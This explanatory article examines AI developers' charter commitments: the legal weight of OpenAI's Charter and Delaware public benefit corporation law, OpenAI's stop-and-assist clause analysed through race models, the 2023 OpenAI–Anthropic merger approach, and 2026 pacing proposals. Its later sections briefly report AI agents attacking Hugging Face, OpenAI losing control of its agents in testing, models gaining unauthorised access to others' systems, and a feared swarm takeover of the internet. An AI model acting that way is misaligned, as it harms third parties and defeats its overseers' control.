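# Charter commitments at AI developers: cooperation, benefit-sharing and the priority of safety

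## What a charter is and which promises are legally binding

A charter commitment is a promise about conduct that a company writes into a founding or governing document. Some developers of advanced AI have made such promises because their founders expected the technology to do great good or great harm, and doubted that a company run purely for its shareholders would handle it well. OpenAI and Anthropic offer the most to examine. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

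Some of the promises concern cooperation. In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, the company promises to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions". Others concern sharing benefits. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for the public good, as the news site bdnews24 reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). Others put safety ahead of profit. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lets the directors of its business consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

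These promises differ a good deal in legal weight. The promise to cooperate appears on a web page that OpenAI wrote and posted on its own. The rule about safety decisions is in a document that OpenAI filed with the State of Delaware, and is also backed by an agreement with a public official.

The word "charter" has more than one meaning. Lawyers use "corporate charter" for the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company under a US state's law and sets its purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. The OpenAI Charter is not a charter in that sense. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, uses the word in close to its legal sense when she writes of "Anthropic's charter" in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), because she means the purpose in Anthropic's certificate.

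### Five kinds of document, from weakest to strongest

A rough way to rank the documents is by whose consent a company needs to change them. This usually also shows who can complain if the company breaks a promise in them.

A company can publish principles on its website without anyone's consent, and readers have no claim in court if it breaks them. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words did not bind it legally, as the Associated Press noted in a report on Boston 25 News. Speeches are not legally binding either. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing AI systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is clear, but a later chief executive could drop it.

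The OpenAI Charter has slightly more legal backing than most web pages. The California memorandum requires OpenAI's business to publish it, and Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the business will use its principles, but the legal effect of these measures is uncertain. Not For Private Gain is a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed OpenAI's recommitment to the Charter's best-known promise, to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it, but the coalition concluded that the promise would bind the business legally only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has not done so. The memorandum also does not list edits to the Charter among the changes that require notice to California.

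An internal safety policy is usually more detailed than a charter, with tests to run and measures to take at set levels of danger. The detail makes a breach easier to spot, but the company can still replace the policy. For example, the critic Nathan Calvin faults Anthropic because version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's list of criticisms. Employees and commentators can object to such a change, but an outsider who wants to go to court needs a separate law that makes the published policy legally relevant.

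A contract is different because a second party can sue to enforce it, but the two parties can also agree to change or drop it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the technology that Microsoft could use. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the exclusion left its nonprofit free to keep such systems off the market. When the companies renegotiated in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud provider, Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The AGI exclusion was also removed, according to Not For Private Gain. The public perhaps had the largest interest in that clause, but had no say because it was not a party to the contract.

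Contracts can also protect a mission by limiting legal challenges from the people most likely to object to it. From 2019, investors and employees in OpenAI's for-profit arm signed agreements that its obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even at the cost of their own stakes, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Such a term makes it hard for an investor to sue the company for putting its principles ahead of returns, but it gives nobody outside the company a right to make it do so.

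The certificate of incorporation is harder to alter. Under Delaware's general rules, the board must propose an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. A certificate can set a stricter requirement or give one class of stock a veto. OpenAI's business cannot change its stated mission without written approval from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The public can also inspect the certificate. Willison (2026) found successive versions of Anthropic's in a folder shared by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who had obtained them from the State of Delaware.

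Those versions also show that a certificate can change without much notice. In 2021 Anthropic's stated public benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions replaced that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's purpose has changed more. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes a passage from its original certificate that mentioned funding AI research and open-sourcing the resulting technology "when applicable". The later text, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, does not emphasize open source. If a company breaks its certificate, the right to complain generally belongs to its stockholders or, at a nonprofit, to its directors and the state.

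An agreement with a state attorney general is the hardest of the five to escape. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and supervises its charities. OpenAI's memorandum with California ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI needs the agreement of an official who holds no shares in the company. The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes under it. A future attorney general could still agree to end the memorandum, or could leave it in force and never go to court to enforce it.

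### Whom directors serve

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone or something else. Company directors have this duty, and most of the debate over AI developers' legal forms is about whom or what the directors must serve.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may favour workers, customers or the public only where doing so serves that end, as Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. The duty is strictest when control of the company is for sale. Under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, directors must then seek the best price reasonably available. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police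 a public forum, refusing him would have gone against their duty, because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, the public aim in its certificate for which it holds its assets. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its certificate rules out "the private gain of any person". Building AGI is one way to serve that purpose, not the purpose itself, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said. The open letter from Not For Private Gain therefore concluded that a transaction that clearly threatens the charitable purpose would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal stake had approved it. The public normally cannot bring such a case itself. Under Delaware law, the attorney general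 represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identified in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The OpenAI Charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This is a fair, if grand, description of the legal position of directors of a nonprofit with that purpose. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* pointed out that OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 because the directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable equity. The directors were legally free to put the mission first, but the company depended on investors and employees who had no legal duty to do so.

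### Delaware's law on public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form of for-profit company that Delaware created in 2013. The rules are short. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must manage the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
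- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit in its certificate.

The section does not weight or rank the three considerations a board balances. A board can be balancing properly whether it accepts lower profits for the sake of safety or makes the opposite choice. OpenAI's certificate departs from this default for safety and security, where only the mission counts. Anthropic's prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the ordinary three-way balance.

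The same section limits legal challenges to the balance directors strike. A director has no duty to any person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so directors of a company whose stated beneficiary is humanity owe humanity no legally enforceable duty. Directors satisfy their duty to stockholders and the company if their decision is informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director "interested". Only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance.

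On July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the Delaware Court of Chancery gave the first written explanation by a court of how these rules apply when control of a PBC changes hands. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running short of cash and accepted a rescue that would let two lenders raise their holding from about 25 percent of its stock to about 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had approved the deal, alleging that it had not looked hard enough for a better one. The judge held that the *Revlon* rule does not apply to a PBC, because a duty to seek the best price is incompatible with a duty to balance three interests. He dismissed the case. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only its search for better financial terms. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply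 to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that they would have had to allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. The judge left open whether a court might examine the reasonableness of a PBC board's balancing more closely in a later sale.

Before *Drakes Landing*, some scholars thought the PBC form was close to redundant. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that courts already defer to the business decisions of careful directors without conflicts, so a director of an ordinary company who wants to consider the public is largely safe. The ruling partly answers this criticism by letting PBC directors turn down the highest bidder for the sake of the mission, which Gadinis's hypothetical Twitter board could not do. The rest of the criticism still seems right, because directors who inform themselves and have no conflict can choose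 money over the public benefit and be protected nearly as well as directors who choose the public benefit.

A company can also give up the status. In 2020, Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority vote to adopt or leave the form, so an ordinary stockholder vote is enough unless the company's certificate of incorporation sets a higher threshold.

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards used to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment. The board chooses the objectives and standards itself, and the statute does not require the company to publish the statement. Anthropic has gone further and promised a public report every year. Its 2026 report assesses progress under five headings, including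 solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. OpenAI's memorandum with California requires it to publish a report at least once a year.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that it "cannot assure" anyone of achieving its "Company Purpose". The capitalised term appears 42 times in the document, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

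### How OpenAI and Anthropic reached their present forms

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit in 2015 and raised $130.5 million from donors. By 2019 it had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it wanted, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted the loss of nonprofit control, and in May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan. The reorganisation closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes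 as having the same mission as the Foundation.

Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021. Its seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had written most of the OpenAI Charter. In 2023 the company amended its certificate to create a special share, the Class T stock, for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and use the share to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the change to the close of its Series C funding round. The company submitted a draft prospectus confidentially to the US securities regulator in June 2026 and filed the public version on October 26. WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026) reported that the shares began trading on November 19, 2026, with an offer price of $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic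 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

There is little precedent for a listed PBC of that size. The Associated Press named the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems as earlier examples, all far smaller. Most of the large technology companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic are conventional corporations, and Musk's xAI has become part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

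| Developer | Legal form, December 2026 | Publicly traded? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC (OpenAI Group) under the control of a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | No |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, with a trust that elects directors | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Google | Through Google's parent, Alphabet |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
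| Meta | Conventional corporation | Yes |
| Microsoft | Conventional corporation | Yes |

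## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival

The best-known promise in the OpenAI Charter is to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This stop-and-assist clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI included it because it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

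The promise follows from how OpenAI defined its mission. The company intends to build safe AGI itself, but it also counts the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others do so. Losing to a careful rival is therefore an acceptable result under that mission, though most investors would disagree.

### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI defined neither of the two tests a rival must pass. "Value-aligned" could mean that the rival shares OpenAI's mission, or that it would build systems whose goals match human values. "Safety-conscious" could mean only that the rival takes the dangers seriously, or that its precautions are good enough, which is a harder test to meet. The wording does not require the rival to be safer than OpenAI.

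OpenAI offers "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" only as what a typical trigger "might be". Success presumably means building AGI, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but this is hard to show before many people have used the system. The best evidence of a rival's progress is also secret, so unless the rival shared it, OpenAI would have to estimate the odds from released models, hiring and rumour.

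The Charter doesn't say who should make these judgements, what standard of evidence applies or how often to check. In 2018 the nonprofit's board was the obvious candidate. Today it could be the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the board of OpenAI Group or the chief executive, all of whom have reasons to want OpenAI to win.

OpenAI's obligations at that point are just as unclear, because the company left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Assisting could mean lending a few safety researchers, or handing over staff, data centres and the company's most advanced models. To stop competing, OpenAI might only have to stop training larger models while it continues to sell ChatGPT, or it might have to leave the market. The rival would also have to agree. And if two leading companies agree that one of them will withdraw, antitrust authorities are likely to take an interest.

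Other parts of the Charter are in tension with this clause. OpenAI wrote that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to affect how AGI turns out, a position it would give up by standing aside. It also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but standing aside would leave one fewer leading developer and make the rival stronger.

### Why standing aside could make a race safer

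The theoretical case for such a promise is older than OpenAI. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

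A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than another team winning. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions.

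With two teams and both µ and enmity (*e*) equal to 1, the teams settle at a safety level of one half, so half of such races end in disaster. With three teams, two-thirds of races end in disaster, and with five, 80 percent do. If enmity in the two-team race falls to one half, the teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

A lab that honoured the stop-and-assist clause would reduce the number of teams by one. It would also show low enmity by treating a rival's success as nearly as good as its own. Armstrong and colleagues recommended joint projects and common aims, among other measures, to reduce enmity, and thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

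In a second version of the model, every team knows how capable the others are, which is closer to the situation OpenAI had in mind. The most capable team always wins, but its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore take precautions only up to *s* = Δ/*e*, because beyond that point the runner-up would gain by cutting safety and overtaking.

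A leader therefore skimps on safety only when its lead is narrow. If the runner-up drops out, the leader only has to stay ahead of the team in third place. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and 0.6 ahead of the third team could then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.6.

Some of the model's other results are less favourable to the clause. More information usually makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team race with µ and *e* equal to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50 percent when neither team knows either team's capability to about 67 percent when both teams know both. But to apply the Charter's trigger, a lab has to find out how close its rivals are. Extra teams sometimes make the race safer. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because a weak team that took risks with safety is then less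 likely to win.

The model also assumes that every team gains the same safety from a given loss of speed, so it does not matter which of two equally capable teams steps aside. In reality the choice could matter a great deal, which is presumably why OpenAI limited its promise to certain rivals.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, argued that racing can become a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them took care but each has reason to cut corners. Close competitors make the problem worse, and the paper cited the stop-and-assist clause as a step a company might take to avoid it.

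They treated each company as choosing whether to cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or to defect. A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect. If the chance that the other company cooperates is *p*, a company should cooperate when its expected payoff from cooperating, *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, is greater than its expected payoff from defecting, *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

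In these terms, OpenAI's promise mainly raises *b* for a careful rival. Such a company normally risks being overtaken by a less careful one, and it has less to fear if OpenAI has promised to help it rather than compete. The promise also rewards a rival for being visibly careful. But both effects depend on the rival believing the promise. Askell and colleagues warned that an unclear agreement may leave no sharp line between keeping and breaking it, and nearly every term of the stop-and-assist clause is unclear.

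The clause also commits OpenAI to more than Askell and colleagues' argument requires. They stressed that companies can agree on a minimum level of precaution and still compete in research. Proposals for developers to slow down together also do not require anyone to pick a winner. Askell and colleagues also doubted that AI development has an endpoint. If companies will always be competing to stay ahead, a promise that depends on someone nearing the end is difficult to apply.

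### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show which judgement matters most. A lab has a 40 percent chance of beating its only rival. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the lab stands aside, the risk falls to 4 percent. The lab values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and the rival's success at *v*, which equals 1 − *e* in the race model.

Racing is worth 0.9(0.4 + 0.6*v*) to the lab, and standing aside is worth 0.96*v*. The two are equal when 0.42*v* = 0.36, so the lab should stand aside only if *v* is above about 0.86.

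That is a demanding threshold. Standing aside cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than half, yet a lab that considers the rival's success four-fifths as good as its own should still race. It would be giving up a 40 percent chance of the outcome it likes best, and six percentage points of safety do not make up for that. The threshold moves if the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Lab should stand aside if *v* is above |
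|---|---|
| No change | 0.86 |
| The lab's chance of winning is 10%, not 40% | 0.60 |
| The risk if both race is 30%, not 10% | 0.52 |
| The risk if the lab stands aside is 9%, not 4% | 0.97 |

The rival in the original example has a 60 percent chance of winning. If the race were likely to end within two years, those odds would probably meet the Charter's suggested trigger, leaving only the question of whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious enough.

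Outsiders could gather evidence about the odds and the risks, but *v* is the lab's opinion of the motives and judgement of a company it is trying to beat. A small bias is enough to change the answer, since a lab that puts *v* at 0.8 when it should be 0.9 will race when it should have stopped. The bias probably runs in that direction, because people who choose to build AGI at one company and not another may well believe that their own would handle it better.

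### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to doing what the clause describes in the days after its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

Palazzolo reported in The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that OpenAI's directors had approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The approach was part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. He turned down both the job and the merger, according to two people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023).

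Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who took part in the board's discussions, gave a fuller account under oath in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he dated the proposal to the weekend after the dismissal, probably Saturday, November 18. Anthropic would have merged with OpenAI and taken over its leadership. He did not know which side had made contact first. Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, joined a call with the board, where they expressed excitement but also raised practical challenges. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Helen Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief and ended over practical obstacles that he could not identify.

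Toner disputed this account on social media after the transcript came out, according to the Marketing AI Institute. She later testified that she had seen the merger as one option among difficult choices when OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign, according to a summary in Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*.

The episode is weak evidence about how OpenAI would apply the clause. The plan broadly resembled what the clause describes, since OpenAI would have stopped competing with a rival whose founders had made safety their cause, and would have put its staff and technology under that rival's leaders. But in these accounts, the board needed a chief executive and a way to hold the company together, and had not concluded that Anthropic was about to reach AGI first. Most observers at the time thought OpenAI's models were stronger.

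The failed merger is better evidence about the obstacles. Most of the directors were apparently open to it, but it failed at once because the other company would not go ahead. Any case-by-case agreement under the clause could fail for the same reason.

Another obstacle is disagreement inside OpenAI about what the mission allows. Sutskever described a meeting where executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. The stop-and-assist clause makes sense only if Toner's position can sometimes be correct, because a company that stops competing may not survive in recognisable form. OpenAI would need its executives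 and staff to carry out the clause, and in 2023 many of them were ready to leave over Altman's removal, which was a much smaller change.

### The clause since the 2025 reorganisation

OpenAI did not mention the Charter when it proposed its new structure in December 2024. The attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to bring the Charter back. According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

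The two states' terms differ in strength. The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the Charter as the principles OpenAI Group will use, but the only clear duty it sets out is to publish the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice announced a commitment to use the principles, which sounds more like a duty to act. That commitment is still loose, because the principles include technical leadership, and OpenAI could say it was using them while trying to stay ahead of everyone else.

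It is also unclear which version of the Charter the California memorandum covers. Paragraph 4 refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address. If that means the version online in October 2025, OpenAI would break the agreement by deleting the stop-and-assist clause. If it means whatever OpenAI publishes at that address, the company could edit the page and still comply.

Because OpenAI left the clause out of its certificate of incorporation, any legal force it has probably has to come through the directors' other duties. Not For Private Gain argued that the Foundation's mission might in some circumstances require OpenAI not to compete. For OpenAI Group's directors, much depends on whether a decision to stop competing falls under the rule that they consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If it does, they must ignore the cost to stockholders, but if it counts as business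 strategy, they must weigh that cost, which would be enormous. OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", which supports treating the decision as a safety issue, but Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a later update that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the rule's scope.

The attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. California has since sued OpenAI, after agents running on its experimental models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Those laws are easier to enforce in court than the stop-and-assist clause would be, because a judge would find it harder to decide whether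 a competitor was value-aligned than whether a company misled its customers.

On April 26, OpenAI published another set of principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause is not among them. In the closest passage, under resilience, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

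That passage is broader than the clause in some ways, since it includes governments and does not depend on a rival being ahead. It also implies that OpenAI might pause. But Altman only described what he expects to happen. He committed the company to nothing specific, gave no trigger, and did not mention ending competition or helping another project reach AGI first.

He did not say that the new principles replace the Charter either. Under the principle of adaptability, he promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, so silently withdrawing the clause would also break a promise in the newer document. In a policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles. The Charter was still on its website on June 24, with the clause intact. OpenAI had told two attorneys general that it would use the Charter, but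 it now puts forward the five principles in its policy work.

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to explain how the two fit together. In September 2026, with the report due soon, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in it whether the company still stands by the stop-and-assist commitment and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. There was no sign of a published report by early December.

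### Whether the trigger has already been met

Much of the case that OpenAI should already have stopped competing can be made from statements by its own people. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI, and that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". The term ends in January 2029, which was a little over two years away by December 2026. "Probably" means better than even, so if Altman has not become more pessimistic, his forecast is about to fall inside the Charter's two-year window.

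Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the rival OpenAI promised to assist. Its models compete with OpenAI's best, its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its chief executive wrote most of the OpenAI Charter. In 2023, OpenAI's directors were willing to consider putting him in charge of both companies. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that Anthropic falls far short of being value-aligned.

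California's complaint also contains signs of the hurried race that OpenAI feared in 2018. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI could answer that Altman was talking about AGI from any developer, whereas the clause concerns the chances of one project. If the overall chance is 60 percent and several companies are competing, it may be that none of them has a better-than-even chance of being first. This answer works only if "success" means being first. The Charter's suggested trigger does not require the project to be first, and several evenly matched companies could each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

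A stronger reply relies on the words "before we do". OpenAI can maintain that it is ahead, or at least level, and that no rival is coming close to AGI before it. This argument is hard to fault on the wording, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the leading companies keep their most advanced work private. But it means the promise has no effect when it would be most useful. Armstrong and colleagues and Askell and colleagues both concluded that the danger is greatest when the leaders are close together, which is also when each of them can believe that it is in front.

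OpenAI could also question whether Anthropic passes the two tests. Anthropic now has public stockholders, and Not For Private Gain noted that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. OpenAI might add that it wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, as Altman wrote in April, and that it does not trust a competitor to do the same. As in the invented example, OpenAI could justify racing without thinking badly of Anthropic, as long as it thought Anthropic's success somewhat less valuable than its own.

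If OpenAI stood aside for Anthropic, it would still leave Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers in the race. In the simplest version of the race model, with µ and *e* equal to 1, going from five teams to four reduces the risk of disaster only from 80 to 75 percent. This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but OpenAI knew in 2018 that it might have many rivals and did not limit the promise to a race between two. The objection also leaves out OpenAI's promise to assist the safer rival. OpenAI's staff and computing power could widen Anthropic's lead over everyone else, and in the model a wider lead lets the leader take more precautions.

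Lastly, OpenAI could point out that it promised to work out the details in agreements, and that no such agreement exists. That would excuse it from providing any particular form of assistance, but not from assessing how close its rivals are or approaching one that qualified. OpenAI has not published any such assessment or said who at the company would make it.

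## Promises to cooperate that depend on what other developers do

The stop-and-assist clause is the most demanding of the OpenAI Charter's promises about working with others. Most of the rest appear under the heading "Cooperative orientation" and require much less of the company. OpenAI promised to cooperate with research and policy institutions, said it was seeking to create a global community to address AGI's challenges, and committed to providing public goods that would help society on the way to AGI.

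OpenAI has had little trouble keeping the first promise. It helped found an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and in November 2026 it agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work from inside the company. But it never said how much it would cooperate or with whom, so it is hard to think of anything that would break the promise.

The international community has made less progress. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. No such authority exists. In September 2026 OpenAI was still calling for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

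The Charter's statement on publishing is more a forecast than a promise. In 2018, OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It later published less. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition as well as safety. The Charter had not mentioned competition as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI has continued to publish safety research, and in November 2026 it released a record of its models' progress that it considered commercially sensitive.

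OpenAI made none of these promises depend on its rivals. But its 2023 essay also suggested an agreement that would depend on them, in which the leading developers would limit how much AI capability grows each year. In September 2026 the heads of several of those companies took up the idea in public.

### Slowing down if others do too

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) since about the summer. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had persuaded him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

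He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he wrote that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, gives an example of how the second step might work. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success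 rate, its developer would have to show that the model met set alignment standards before developing or deploying it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how much they use AI to improve AI.

The same day, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

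Altman soon gave a longer reply, which The Free Press Journal quoted at length. OpenAI now prepares a "safety case" before large training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead. Altman accepted that such measures slow the company down, and wrote that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness. He hoped other developers would build on the practice but did not make it conditional on their doing so. He stressed that pacing does not mean stopping, and he set no limit on speed.

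Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" to allow time for alignment, but he promised no action and set no conditions.

Anthropic's prospectus is more explicit about the condition. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will host evaluators unilaterally but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. He also reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to limit. A prospectus describes a company's plans and risks to investors, so it would not oblige Anthropic to slow down even if every rival agreed to.

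In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition does not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would decide whether it had been met.

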